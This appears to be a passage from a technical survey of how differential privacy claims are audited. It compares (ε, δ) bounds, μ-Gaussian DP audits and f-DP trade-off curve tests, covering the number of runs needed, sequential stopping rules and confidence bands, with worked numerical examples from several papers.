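An auditor who relies on the midpoint attack can miss large bugs. Ted plots the trade-off curve for a claim of ε = 2 at δ = 10^-5, and its corner lies where both error rates are about 12%. Against a Gaussian mechanism correctly calibrated to this claim, the midpoint attack has error rates of about 40%. The noise would have to be about 4.7 times too small before the attack's error rates fell below 12% and refuted the claim.

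### How many runs the tail requires

The poster for *Unleashing the Power of Randomization in Auditing Differentially Private ML* (2023) notes that sampling error in a measured rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and proposes planting several canaries in each run to reduce it. Rare events are harder to measure than this scaling suggests, because the precision depends on how many times the event occurs. Estimating a false positive rate to within about 10% takes around 100 false positives, which at a threshold of 4.877 requires about 190 million runs without the record.

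The next table shows the bound at 95% confidence when the counts match their expected values, again with δ = 10^-5 and Clopper-Pearson limits.

| Runs on each dataset | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 4.877 | Best threshold for that number of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 1 million | 0.8 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 100 million | 0.8 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

With a million runs, an auditor does much better with a threshold near 4 than with the theoretical optimum, which typically produces at most one false positive. Even with a billion runs, the bound on ε is about 0.1 too low. Nasr and colleagues explained the general problem in 2023. (ε, δ)-DP concerns outcomes with probability on the order of δ, and an auditor needs many runs to see even one. Nasr and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the mechanism's curve is Gaussian.

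Sampling error can also make a strong attack look weak. Aketi, Ullah and Gade (2026), in *Canaries in the Bank*, used the standard formula to audit Private Evolution, a method for producing synthetic text. Users vote for the candidate texts closest to their own, and the method selects candidates using noisy vote totals. The auditors planted a user whose records were random strings, along with matching candidates. When present, the planted user took part in each trial with a probability of 10%. From a million trials with the user and a million without, the best of five planted users gave a lower bound of 1.11, compared with the proved upper bound of ε = 1.695 at δ = 10^-5.

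Aketi and colleagues describe this as about two-thirds of the theoretical limit, but most of the shortfall probably comes from the limited number of trials. Even if no other votes obscured the planted user's, a million trials with the same confidence limits would typically certify an ε of about 1.0 for one user and about 1.1 for the best of five.

### Why the auditor fixes δ first

One pair of error rates cannot determine both ε and δ. The midpoint attack rules out every ε below 0.81 when δ is close to zero, and it also rules out ε = 0.5 with any δ below 0.18. To report a single ε, the auditor has to choose a δ, and the natural choice is the one the developer claims. Developers normally set δ well below one divided by the number of people in the dataset, because otherwise a mechanism that publishes one random person's full record would meet the definition.

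The choice of δ hardly affects a bound computed from common errors. The midpoint attack gives 0.81 at δ = 10^-3, 10^-5 or 10^-7. The mechanism's true ε, however, changes a great deal:

| δ | True ε | Best threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 3.14 | 3.64 | 4.2 in 1,000 | 1.4 in 10,000 |
| 10^-5 | 4.38 | 4.88 | 5.3 in 100,000 | 5.4 in 10 million |
| 10^-7 | 5.35 | 5.85 | 6.2 in 10 million | 2.5 in a billion |

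The same attack on the same mechanism therefore looks less tight when the developer states a smaller δ. An auditor who has the mechanism's full privacy curve can check it at a larger δ, where the best event is more common. This tests the implementation but does not examine the tail of the privacy loss.

*Your Privacy Depends on Others* (2026) describes a practical case where checking a single δ is not enough. A system gives each person an individual privacy budget by sampling that person's data more or less often. If the system matches the sampling rates to a single (ε, δ) pair, people with the same stated guarantee can face very different risks.

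### Searching over ε and δ together

Fixing δ makes bugs harder to find. *Group and Attack* (Lokna et al., 2023) points out that earlier tools fixed either ε or δ while looking for a violation, although many (ε, δ) pairs lead to the same algorithm. A violation of any pair in such a group exposes a fault in the code they all share.

The textbook formula for Gaussian noise, for example, adds too little noise when ε is large. With sensitivity 1, it gives σ = 0.303 both for ε = 16 at δ = 10^-5 and for ε = 6.32 at δ = 0.2. Refuting the first privacy claim directly would take more than 100 billion runs on each dataset, because the auditor needs an event about nine million times as likely with the record as without it. To refute the second, the auditor can use an event with a detection rate of 39.6% and a false positive rate of 0.018%. Subtracting δ from the detection rate and dividing by the false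 positive rate gives a ratio of about 1,080, but the claim allows at most 557. About 100,000 runs on each dataset would be enough to show this violation.

Lokna and colleagues built the idea into a tool called Delta-Siege. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Curator Attack*, set out its steps:

1. Delta-Siege runs the mechanism on two adjacent datasets and estimates the likelihood ratio of each output.
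2. It takes as its event all outputs whose ratio exceeds a threshold, and estimates the event's probability on both datasets. It repeats this for many thresholds.
3. The two probabilities for each threshold rule out a range of (ε, δ) guarantees. A function ρ(ε, δ) ranks these guarantees, giving the same value to pairs that count as equivalent. Delta-Siege keeps the weakest guarantee that any of the events rules out.
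4. It converts this guarantee into an ε at the claimed δ by finding the ε that has the same value of ρ.

The tool found vulnerabilities, several of them previously unknown, in most of the frameworks that Lokna and colleagues tested. It outperformed the best existing auditing tools in 84% of cases. The violations it reported could also help locate the precise cause of a bug, a feature no other differential privacy testing tool offered in 2023.

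The last step can overstate ε if ρ doesn't match the mechanism's own curve. Wang and colleagues use ρ = e^(-2ε)/δ as one illustration. In the running example, with perfect estimates of every probability, the strongest evidence under this function is at ε = 1.76 and δ = 0.035. Converting it to δ = 10^-5 gives ε = 5.83, well above the true 4.377. Wang and colleagues report that Delta-Siege can both accept false claims and reject true ones on the Gaussian mechanism. The violation found in the third step doesn't depend on this conversion, so an auditor can confirm the violation at that (ε, δ) pair directly with fresh runs.

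### What the audit gains by assuming nothing

The direct formula gives a low number at the midpoint because other mechanisms could have produced the same error rates. Suppose randomized response gives the true answer 69.1% of the time. An attacker who believes the answer has both error rates at 30.9%, the same as in the midpoint attack on the Gaussian mechanism. But this randomized response satisfies pure DP with ε = 0.81, so its ε at δ = 10^-5 is no higher than that. No valid method could therefore report more than 0.81 from these error rates alone. An auditor who assumed a Gaussian curve would report 4.377 for both mechanisms and wrongly conclude that randomized response violates its guarantee.

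The formula also works when a mechanism's behavior changes in the tail. Suppose a faulty version of the running example prints the person's record in plain text once in every 1,000 runs. Its ε at δ = 10^-5 is infinite, but the error rates at the midpoint barely change, and a Gaussian curve fitted to them would still have μ close to 1. If the auditor takes the printed record as the event, a million runs on each dataset would produce about 1,000 detections and no false positives. The formula then gives a lower bound on ε of about 5.5, which refutes the claim of 4.377.

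## Audits for μ-Gaussian DP: one parameter from ordinary errors

If an auditor knows that a mechanism adds Gaussian noise, they can rule out randomized response and other mechanisms with different curves as explanations for the error rates. Only μ remains unknown, and a thousand runs produce enough ordinary errors to estimate it. Nasr and colleagues introduced this audit in 2023. They compare it to estimating the mean and variance of Gaussian data from a few samples, then inferring the tails without observing them.

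### From two error rates to μ, and from μ to ε

Every attack on a μ-Gaussian DP mechanism must lie on or above the Gaussian trade-off curve. Solving that limit for μ gives the evaluation function:

μ ≥ Φ^-1(1 - FPR) - Φ^-1(FNR)

As in the (ε, δ) audit, the auditor replaces each error rate with its upper confidence limit. To report ε, the auditor puts the resulting μ into the exact conversion between Gaussian and approximate DP and solves for ε at the chosen δ.

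In the running example, the midpoint attack's two error rates are both 0.309. Φ^-1(0.691) is 0.5 and Φ^-1(0.309) is -0.5, so μ = 0.5 - (-0.5) = 1, which converts to ε = 4.377 at δ = 10^-5. The (ε, δ) formula gave ε = 0.81 from the same two rates.

The table shows the bounds at 95% confidence when the counts match their expected values. The μ audit uses the midpoint threshold throughout, and the direct audit uses the best threshold for each number of runs.

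| Runs on each dataset | Bound on μ | ε converted from μ | ε from the (ε, δ) formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.95 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| 100,000 | 0.98 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| 1 million | 0.99 | 4.35 | 3.3 |

The direct formula needs about 100 million runs to reach the 4.1 that the μ audit reaches with 10,000.

### Why the threshold hardly matters

Suppose the outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 without the canary and mean 1 with it, both with standard deviation σ. For a threshold z, the false positive rate is 1 - Φ(z/σ) and the false negative rate is Φ((z - 1)/σ). Applying Φ^-1 to 1 minus the false positive rate gives z/σ, and applying it to the false negative rate gives (z - 1)/σ. These are the distances from the two means to the threshold in standard deviations. For any threshold, their difference is 1/σ, which is the mechanism's μ.

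This independence holds exactly only with unlimited runs. Nasr and colleagues plotted both formulas against the threshold for σ = 1 and 5,000 observations. The μ audit gave roughly the same bound across the range of the data, while the direct bound varied widely. Expected values for the running example, with 5,000 runs on each dataset, show where the independence breaks down:

| Threshold | Bound on μ | ε converted from μ | ε from the (ε, δ) formula |
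|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 4.0 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 0.91 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| 2.5 | 0.82 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 3.5 | 0.42 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

At a threshold of 3.5, the auditor expects only one false positive in 5,000 runs, and the confidence limit on such a small count is very loose.

An auditor can therefore fix the threshold at the midpoint in advance and lose almost nothing. Many auditors instead try several thresholds and report the largest bound. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) shows that this makes the stated confidence level wrong unless the auditor corrects for the search. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds are "technically not valid" but report them anyway, as is customary, so their published figures are somewhat high.

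### A thousand observations against 100 million

The main comparison by Nasr and colleagues uses the worst case for DP-SGD. The training set is empty apart from the canary, and the attacker sees every update. At each step, the attacker takes the dot product of the noisy gradient sum and the canary's gradient, which gives one observation from a normal distribution. One training run can supply thousands of these observations.

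The experiments covered guarantees between ε = 1 and ε = 6 at δ = 10^-5, with results averaged over 20 repetitions. The μ audit gave a tight estimate from about 1,000 observations, while the (ε, δ) formula needed 100 million. According to an appendix, the formula needs about 250 million in one case, roughly 5,000 times as many as the μ audit used. Calling the μ audit's estimate tight is a little generous for the smallest samples, because with a threshold fixed in advance, 1,000 runs on each dataset of the running example would typically certify 3.5 out of 4.377.

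They also give an example in which more data would not help the direct formula. A Gaussian mechanism satisfies ε = 1 at δ = 10^-5, and an attack on it has a false positive rate of 0.23 and a false negative rate of about 0.69. The (ε, δ) formula turns these rates into ε = 0.3, even with unlimited runs, and an auditor might conclude that the proved bound is loose. Yet no attack on this mechanism can do much better at that false positive rate. The μ formula gives 0.24 for the same rates, which converts to ε ≈ 0.9. (The remaining gap comes from rounding: the example takes the mechanism's μ as 0.25, and the exact value is about 0.27.)

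The μ audit can detect bugs that the direct formula misses. In one test, Nasr and colleagues gradually reduced the noise in a DP-SGD step with a claimed ε of 1.27. The μ audit detected the fault once the true ε had risen to 1.57, while the direct formula still missed it at 2.17.

### Randomized response at ε = 1

The formula also applies to error rates from mechanisms that don't use Gaussian noise. Randomized response with ε = 1 flips the answer 26.9% of the time, so an attacker who believes the reported answer has both error rates equal to 0.269. The formula gives μ = 1.23, which is the smallest μ for which this mechanism satisfies Gaussian DP and the same value that follows from the conversion for pure DP.

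Converting that μ gives ε ≈ 5.6 at δ = 10^-5. The mechanism's true ε is 1, so the converted value would falsely indicate a serious violation. The conversion also fails for the Laplace mechanism with ε = 1, although its noise has a single peak and could be mistaken for Gaussian. The best attack on it with equal error rates makes each error 30.3% of the time, which gives μ = 1.03 and a converted ε of about 4.5.

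The mistake lies in the second step. The conversion theorem equates μ-Gaussian DP with a whole family of (ε, δ) guarantees, one for every ε ≥ 0. If an audit shows that a mechanism fails μ-Gaussian DP for every μ below 1.23, then for each such μ the mechanism violates at least one guarantee in the family. The audit doesn't establish that the violation occurs at δ = 10^-5. For randomized response, it occurs at the opposite end of the curve:

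| ε | True δ of randomized response | δ of a Gaussian mechanism with μ = 1.23 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.462 | 0.462 |
| 0.5 | 0.288 | 0.330 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.214 |
| 5.58 | 0 | 0.00001 |

The two mechanisms agree only at ε = 0. The trade-off curve also shows the error. Nasr and colleagues justify the conversion by noting that a lower bound on μ limits how high the mechanism's curve can be at every false positive rate, which is true if the curve is Gaussian. For an unknown mechanism, an attack directly limits the curve only at the attack's own false positive rate. Mixing the attack with blind guessing also limits the curve along two straight lines from the measured point to the corners of the graph. Those lines are the curve of randomized response, so the error rates alone can't support a stronger conclusion.

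### What the auditor may report

The bound on μ is valid for any mechanism. *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) states it as a separate lemma, which requires only that the mechanism satisfies μ-Gaussian DP for some μ. If a developer claims μ = 1 and the audit returns a lower bound of 1.2 at 95% confidence, the claim is false at that confidence, whatever the shape of the mechanism's trade-off curve.

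A lower bound on μ can reveal a bug without disproving a claim stated as an (ε, δ) pair. Suppose the developer derived ε = 4.377 from a Gaussian mechanism with σ = 1, and the audit returns μ ≥ 1.2. The code can't be running that mechanism, so it has a bug. But the audit doesn't show that ε exceeds 4.377, because randomized response with ε = 1 would produce the same result.

Without any assumption about the mechanism, the midpoint attack in the running example establishes only the point at ε = 0. Extending that result to ε = 4.377 at δ = 10^-5 requires the Gaussian assumption.

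The converted ε is a valid lower bound if the mechanism's trade-off curve is Gaussian for some unknown μ. The attacker's score doesn't have to be normally distributed, because processing the output can only weaken the attack and lower the bound. The bound also holds under bugs that change only the amount of noise or the sensitivity, because they change μ but leave the curve Gaussian. If a bug adds a rare leak to a Gaussian mechanism, the converted ε is too low but still a valid lower bound. The converted ε can be too high when the mechanism leaks less in the tail than a Gaussian would, as randomized response and the Laplace mechanism do.

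*What do you want from theory alone?* (2024), a paper on auditing synthetic data, describes the method as one for mechanisms that satisfy μ-Gaussian DP. That condition is too weak to justify the conversion, because randomized response and the Laplace mechanism both satisfy it for a finite μ. When the auditor has no independent reason to believe the curve is Gaussian, the converted ε is a model-dependent estimate, and the report should give μ alongside it.

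The effect of the Gaussian assumption on the bound depends on the attack's success. If an attack makes no errors in 1,000 runs on each dataset, the (ε, δ) formula certifies ε ≥ 5.6, and the conversion from μ gives about 36. Nasr and colleagues audited a faulty DP-SGD implementation that averaged gradients before clipping them. The μ audit gave ε above 35, while no other method exceeded 10. The implementation still added Gaussian noise, so the assumption was reasonable there, but the error counts alone could not have produced a value that large.

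### Checking the assumption

If the trade-off curve is Gaussian, every threshold should give the same μ apart from sampling error, so an auditor can check for a Gaussian curve by comparing thresholds. *Auditing Differential Privacy Guarantees Using Density Estimation* (Koskela and Mohammadi, 2024) describes a mechanism that fails this check. The mechanism adds noise with σ = 0.3 and includes the canary only a quarter of the time, as sub-sampling would. With exact error rates, the formula gives μ = 1.07 at a threshold of 0.5, 2.18 at 1 and 2.74 at 1.5.

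Koskela and Mohammadi found numerically that the mechanism satisfies Gaussian DP with μ of about 2.5. This is too low, because the attack with a threshold of 1.5 already implies a larger μ, and the implied μ rises towards 1/0.3, or about 3.3, as the threshold increases. An audit would have trouble detecting this, because false positives become so rare at the higher thresholds that even 100,000 samples did not bring the lower bound on μ close to 2.5.

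Agreement across thresholds supports the assumption only where the auditor sees enough errors to estimate their rates, so it provides no evidence about leaks that occur once in a million runs. The check can't be run on randomized response, because its two possible outputs leave only one useful threshold.

Auditors can also make the assumption hold. In most of their experiments, Nasr and colleagues included the canary at every step, which removes the effect of sub-sampling and leaves the plain Gaussian mechanism. The audit then tests the clipping and the noise but can't detect a fault in the sampling code. Annamalai and colleagues argue more broadly that audits of this kind are efficient and tight but require aggressive changes to the implementation, and may therefore miss a large class of bugs.

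Ganev, Annamalai and Kulynych (2026), in *Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy in MST and AIM*, took a similar approach with two widely used generators of synthetic tables. Both generators normally use a non-Gaussian mechanism to choose which statistics to measure. The auditors fixed that choice in advance, so the whole privacy budget went to counts with Gaussian noise. From 10,000 trained models they obtained μ ≈ 0.43, compared with a theoretical value of 0.45. Earlier audits at ε = 1 had reported zero.

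Their bound is Bayesian, however, and they caution that such bounds may not have the error rate that a confidence interval guarantees. The final test used about 2,000 models on each dataset. With that many models and 95% Clopper-Pearson limits, even a perfect attack would typically certify only about 0.34.

### How closely real algorithms follow a Gaussian curve

Gomez and colleagues calculate μ from a mechanism's full theoretical trade-off curve, which they get from a numerical accountant, a program that computes the curve to high precision. They find the smallest μ whose Gaussian curve never rises above the mechanism's curve. This μ is the largest value of Φ^-1(1 - FPR) - Φ^-1(FNR) anywhere on the mechanism's curve, so it is a guarantee. An audit evaluates the same expression at one point, which gives a lower bound on that μ.

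For many deployed algorithms, the two curves are nearly identical. One DP-SGD run trained an image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset for 2,000 steps with σ = 9.4, and its developers reported ε = 8 at δ = 10^-5. Its μ is 1.57, with a mismatch of 0.10 percentage points. A Gaussian curve with μ = 2.702 fits the US Census Bureau's TopDown algorithm, which protected the 2020 census. An earlier analysis of TopDown took more than nine hours on 96 processors, and Gomez and colleagues reproduced it in a few seconds on a laptop.

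The fit improves with more noise and more training steps, but depends less regularly on the sampling rate. As a rule of thumb, the mismatch should be below one percentage point for any DP-SGD run with σ of at least 2 and at least 400 steps, assuming add-or-remove adjacency and independent sampling of each record.

On this evidence they argue that developers should report μ instead of ε at a fixed δ. A smaller μ always means a stronger guarantee, even across datasets of different sizes, for which developers would choose different values of δ. μ also directly limits an attacker's chance of success. At μ = 1, an attacker with a 10% chance of guessing a person's attribute before seeing the output has at most a 38.9% chance afterward. The same limit applies to attempts to reconstruct a record or single someone out.

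They don't recommend μ for every mechanism. For randomized response with ε = 1, the Gaussian guarantee implies that an attacker could detect up to 13.7% of records at a 1% false positive rate, but the true maximum is 2.7%. For several other techniques, including the general method of adding noise to a set of scores and reporting the largest, nobody has a closed-form Gaussian guarantee. In these cases, they advise developers to publish the tightest guarantee available, such as the full curve, along with the usual ε.

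A good fit by their measure doesn't justify converting an audited μ into ε at δ = 10^-5. The measure compares absolute error rates, and a mismatch of 0.1 percentage points allows δ to differ by 0.002 or more, which is at least 200 times 10^-5. Their plots do show close agreement at low false positive rates for the training runs they examined. For a mechanism that hasn't been checked at those rates, the auditor needs the mechanism's own trade-off curve, which an f-DP audit can use directly.

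## Audits for f-DP: testing or estimating the whole trade-off curve

If a trade-off curve is known from theory, an f-DP auditor tests whether an attack's errors fall below it. Otherwise, the auditor has to estimate the curve from the mechanism's outputs, which is much harder, and part of it is impossible without assumptions about the mechanism.

### Testing a claimed curve

Suppose a developer claims that a mechanism is f-DP for some curve f. The auditor runs an attack and computes upper confidence limits on its false positive and false negative rates. If the limit on the false negative rate is below the value of f at the limit on the false positive rate, the auditor can reject the claim at that confidence level.

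In the running example, suppose the developer claims μ = 1, but a bug makes the code use σ = 0.8 instead of 1. The midpoint attack then has false positive and false negative rates of 26.6% each. With 1,000 runs on each dataset, the upper confidence limit on each rate is typically 29.5%. At a false positive rate of 29.5%, the claimed curve requires a false negative rate of at least 32.3%, so the audit refutes the claim.

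### Ordered families of curves

To turn this yes-or-no test into a lower bound, the auditor needs a family of candidate curves that never cross, with a parameter that sets how low each one lies. Annamalai and colleagues order guarantees by strength, calling one weaker than another if every mechanism that satisfies the second also satisfies the first. The auditor compares the two confidence limits with each curve, and the lowest curve that the limits rule out gives the bound. Testing many curves does not lower the confidence level, because every rejection is correct as long as both limits hold.

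The Gaussian trade-off curves are ordered by μ, and those of the Laplace mechanism are ordered by ε. The (ε, δ) curves are ordered only if the auditor fixes δ. For example, neither (1, 0.01)-DP nor (2, 10^-5)-DP implies the other.

Curves from different families often cross. The Gaussian curve for μ = 1 and the Laplace curve for ε = 1 cross at a false positive rate of about 24%. At a 1% false positive rate, an attack can detect 9.2% of records under the Gaussian mechanism and 2.7% under the Laplace mechanism. But the Laplace mechanism is slightly less private when the false positive and false negative rates are equal, because an attack can get both down to 30.3%, compared with 30.9% for the Gaussian mechanism. An attack with both error rates at 30.6% would therefore refute the Gaussian claim but not the Laplace claim.

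Many mechanisms have no formula for their trade-off curve. For DP-SGD, Nasr and colleagues use a numerical accountant based on the privacy loss distribution, which is the distribution of the log-likelihood ratio between outputs on two adjacent datasets. The accountant computes the exact ε for any δ. Each (ε, δ) pair gives straight lines, and the auditor builds the curve from them.

A few pairs can be enough to approximate the exact curve. In the running example, the pairs at ε = 0, 1 and 2 give minimum false negative rates of 90.5%, 60.1% and 30.9% at false positive rates of 1%, 10% and 30.9%, compared with exact values of 90.8%, 61.1% and 30.9%. Leaving out pairs can only lower the computed curve, so an attack that falls below it also falls below the exact curve.

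To get a lower bound from a numerical trade-off curve, an auditor can recompute the curve for several noise levels. More noise raises the curve everywhere, so the curves are ordered. The auditor finds the smallest noise level that the attack rules out and uses the accountant to compute the corresponding ε.

### What the wrong family costs

The choice of family doesn't affect whether a particular curve has been refuted, but it can change the reported ε substantially. The table shows the ε at δ = 10^-5 that an auditor would report for three mechanisms, using the exact error rates of the best attack whose two error rates are equal.

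| Mechanism | Both error rates | True ε | (ε, δ) formula | Laplace family | Gaussian family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 30.9% | 4.38 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 4.38 |
| Laplace, ε = 1 | 30.3% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 4.5 |
| Randomized response, ε = 1 | 26.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.24 | 5.6 |

Each mechanism's own family gives the right ε, which for randomized response means using the (ε, δ) formula. The Gaussian family overstates ε for the other two mechanisms, as it did in the μ audits. A family that leaks less in the tail than the mechanism does understates ε and hides violations. For example, an auditor who assumed Laplace noise would report ε = 0.97 for the Gaussian mechanism and fail to refute a false claim of ε = 1.

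### Testing points separately or together

An auditor can also test a claimed curve one (ε, δ) pair at a time. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) fixes ε, finds the smallest δ that the claimed curve implies, and compares it with a lower bound on δ from an attack. The result can depend on which ε the auditor picks. In the example with σ = 0.8, the claimed curve implies δ = 0.383 at ε = 0, but the midpoint attack's 1,000 runs show that δ is at least 0.411, which refutes the claim. At ε = 0.5, the claimed curve implies δ = 0.238, and the same runs show only that δ is at least 0.220, which does not refute it. At ε = 4.377, the runs give no lower bound above 0.

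Comparing the attack's two confidence limits with the whole curve tests every ε at once, because the curve is the upper edge of all the lines. This comparison needs no further correction, and the auditor doesn't have to guess at which ε the bug will show.

Separate tests are less efficient when each pair gets its own attack or threshold, because each test then adds its own chance of a false alarm. If the auditor divides the allowed error among 100 tests, equally narrow limits require about three times as many runs. The tests can also all miss a bug that pushes the mechanism's curve below the claimed one only between the tested pairs.

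A joint test can cover every threshold with one correction. Shi, Wang and Ma (2026), in *When Are Trade-Off Functions Testable from Finite Samples?*, build one from the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the observed share of outputs beyond any threshold can be from the true probability. At 95% confidence, their test adds a margin of √(ln(80)/(2n)) to each error rate at every threshold, where n is the number of runs on each dataset. For 1,000 runs, the margin is 4.7 percentage points. The test typically needs about 1,200 runs on each dataset to detect the σ = 0.8 bug. An auditor who fixed the threshold at the midpoint in advance would need about 460, but would have to know that the midpoint was a good choice.

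### Estimating the curve from outputs alone

*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) defines an algorithm's true f-DP curve as the highest curve f for which the algorithm is f-DP. Methods that estimate a curve from outputs use one pair of adjacent datasets, and that pair's curve may lie above the true one.

Askin, Dette and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose f-DP Estimation and Auditing in a Black-Box Setting*, estimate the curve without knowing how the mechanism works:

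1. They run the mechanism many times on both datasets and estimate the two output densities with smoothed histograms, as in the density-based audits of pure DP.
2. They approximate the best attack, which answers "present" when the likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold η. Their version uses the ratio of the estimated densities and adds a small random amount to η each time.
3. They calculate the attack's two error rates from the estimated densities. Repeating this for 1,000 values of η between 0 and 15 traces out the curve.

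The random amount deals with ties. The best attack sometimes has to choose at random when the ratio equals η. For the Laplace mechanism with ε = 1, the ratio is exactly e at every output from 1 upwards, but the estimated ratios scatter around e, so the auditor can't tell which outputs are tied. With a slightly blurred threshold, the auditor doesn't need to identify them, and the resulting curve approaches the best attack's curve as the blur shrinks.

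If the densities are continuous and the density estimates converge everywhere, the largest error anywhere on the estimated curve tends to zero as the number of runs grows. This guarantee doesn't bound the error after any particular number of runs.

They tested the Gaussian and Laplace mechanisms, a sub-sampling mechanism, and a small version of DP-SGD that fits one parameter to ten records in ten steps. The Gaussian test was the running example. They used between 100 and a million runs and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. With 1,000 runs, even the worst estimates were fairly close to the true curve, and with 100,000 the error was almost too small to plot. Estimating a curve from 100,000 runs took about half a minute on a laptop, or a minute for DP-SGD.

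These results give little information about the tail. In the running example, a likelihood ratio of 15 corresponds to an output of 3.2 and a false positive rate of about 0.07%. The point that determines ε = 4.377 at δ = 10^-5 has a ratio of about 80, which is beyond the range of thresholds. An estimated curve can therefore look accurate in a plot and still leave that ε undetermined.

The same paper presents an auditor that tests a claimed curve. The auditor first finds the η at which the estimated curve falls furthest below the claimed one. It then trains a nearest-neighbor classifier, which labels an output by a majority vote among similar outputs, to imitate the best attack at that η. It measures the classifier's error rates on fresh outputs and draws a square around them that should contain the best attack's error rates. If the whole square lies below the claimed curve, the auditor reports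 a violation.

For large enough samples, the chance of a false alarm is at most the level that the user chose. The guarantee that the auditor will eventually detect a violation also requires the mechanism's curve to have no straight segments, which excludes the Laplace mechanism. (The paper prints the inequalities in this theorem the wrong way round.)

In the published examples, the auditor refuted a claim of μ = 0.5 for the σ = 1 Gaussian mechanism with ten million training outputs, but not with one million. For DP-SGD, it needed 100 million outputs to refute a claim based on five steps instead of ten.

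The test needs so many outputs mostly because its square has to allow for the difference between the classifier and the best possible attack. In one dimension with a million outputs, this makes the margin about 14 percentage points, while sampling error alone would need only 0.15. Refuting a claim doesn't require this allowance, because every attack's error rates lie on or above the mechanism's curve. Even a weak attack refutes the claim if its error rates fall below the claimed curve. The midpoint attack with Clopper-Pearson limits would typically refute μ = 0.5 after about 150 runs on each dataset.

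### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

An auditor can't calculate the right number of runs in advance, because it depends on the size of the violation, which is unknown. Checking after every run and stopping at the first significant result raises the false alarm rate. In a simulation in *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (Kutta, Dunsche and colleagues, 2026), a standard test with a 5% error rate, repeated after every observation, rejected a true hypothesis about 24% of the time within 200 observations.

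Their own auditor avoids this problem and drops the requirement that the attack be close to the best one:

1. It draws a small initial sample from both datasets and builds a classifier. This can be a ratio of estimated densities or, if the auditor knows that the noise is Gaussian, a simple threshold.
2. It sets the classifier's threshold so that the largest possible square fits between its error rates and the claimed curve. Askin and colleagues used the largest vertical gap, which ignores the uncertainty in the false positive rate.
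3. It keeps drawing one output from each dataset. After every ten pairs, it updates the two error rates, adds a margin to each, and compares the result with the claimed curve.
4. It stops and reports a violation once the adjusted false negative rate falls below the curve. Otherwise, it continues up to a limit, which was 10,000 pairs in the simulations.

The margins are wide enough to allow unlimited checking. They come from a boundary that Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, has only a small chance of ever crossing.

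For a classifier fixed in advance, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most about 5%, and this approximation improves as the initial sample grows. The auditor will eventually detect a violation if the classifier's true error rates lie below the claimed curve. If they don't, the audit can run forever without finding anything, even when the mechanism violates the claim. If the classifier keeps learning from new outputs, the analysis must also assume that the influence of old data on it fades.

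The number of runs needed grows roughly as the inverse square of the gap between the classifier's error rates and the claimed curve. This is within a logarithmic factor of the number needed by an auditor who knew the gap beforehand. In simulations with the Gaussian mechanism, the Laplace mechanism and the same small DP-SGD, the auditor often detected violations after a few hundred outputs. That is far fewer than the ten million for the nearest-neighbor auditor, but most of the reduction comes from measuring only the attack's own errors.

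Kutta and colleagues also compared their method with another sequential auditor, which tests (ε, δ) claims using a kernel-based distance between the two sets of outputs. The test cases were two faulty programs that release an average but use the exact number of records where a private version would add noise. With claimed ε of 0.01 and 0.1, their auditor stopped after an average of 61 to 115 outputs from each dataset. The published figures for the other method are 264 to 920, so theirs needed 75% to 87% fewer outputs. Both methods tested (ε, δ) claims in this comparison, so the reduction doesn't come from using a richer definition of privacy. The kernel-based distance also cannot detect one of the bugs once the claimed ε passes about 0.43, or the other once it passes about 0.34.

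A sequential audit can also reduce the number of canaries that need scoring within a single training run, though the model still has to be trained once. Kutta and colleagues trained one image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 canaries and a proved bound of ε = 6.56 at δ = 10^-5, which corresponds to μ = 1.4. They resampled the canaries' scores 250 times. The auditor never rejected μ = 1.4, rejected μ = 1.2 in about 35% of the trials, and rejected μ = 1.1 in more than 99.5%. It needed fewer than 3,000 scores on average for μ = 1.1 and a few hundred for μ = 0.8.

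### Confidence limits for the whole curve

In their 2025 survey, Annamalai and colleagues wrote that no known method estimated f-DP guarantees with confidence intervals. They also pointed out that several published audits had estimated a full curve but reported an interval valid for only one point on it. They searched the literature in January 2025, and such a method appeared that spring.

Shi and Ma (2025), in *Auditing Differential Privacy in the Black-Box Setting*, construct a band that contains the whole curve at a stated confidence level. They sort the outputs and use each one as a threshold, in both directions. They add a margin to all the error rates and connect the points. At 95% confidence, the margin is 7.7 percentage points for 1,000 runs on each dataset and 0.9 for 100,000.

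The two edges of the band have different guarantees. The upper edge is valid for any mechanism with numerical outputs and any number of runs. An auditor can use it to refute a claim, because it shows that some attack does at least this well. The lower edge limits what any attack could achieve. It is valid only if the likelihood ratio consistently rises or falls as the output increases, as it does for Gaussian and Laplace noise. In that case, the best attack is always a simple threshold.

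No method can provide a useful lower edge without such an assumption. Suppose a mechanism's output is uniform between 0 and 1 on one dataset, and uniform over m tiny intervals on the other, chosen at random from m² intervals of equal size. An attacker who knows the chosen intervals always recognizes the second dataset, with a false positive rate of only 1/m. But if m is large enough compared with the number of runs, the auditor almost never sees two outputs in the same interval, and the two samples look alike.

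Shi and colleagues showed in 2026 that the auditor must restrict the search to a class of output sets with finite VC dimension, a measure of how many different ways the sets can divide up a group of points. Examples include the class of all half-lines and the class of all unions of up to three intervals. For such a class, the upper edge of the band is valid for every mechanism, and the lower edge is valid if the best attacks belong to the class. If the VC dimension is infinite, no test based on a finite number of runs can reliably separate private mechanisms from clearly non-private ones.

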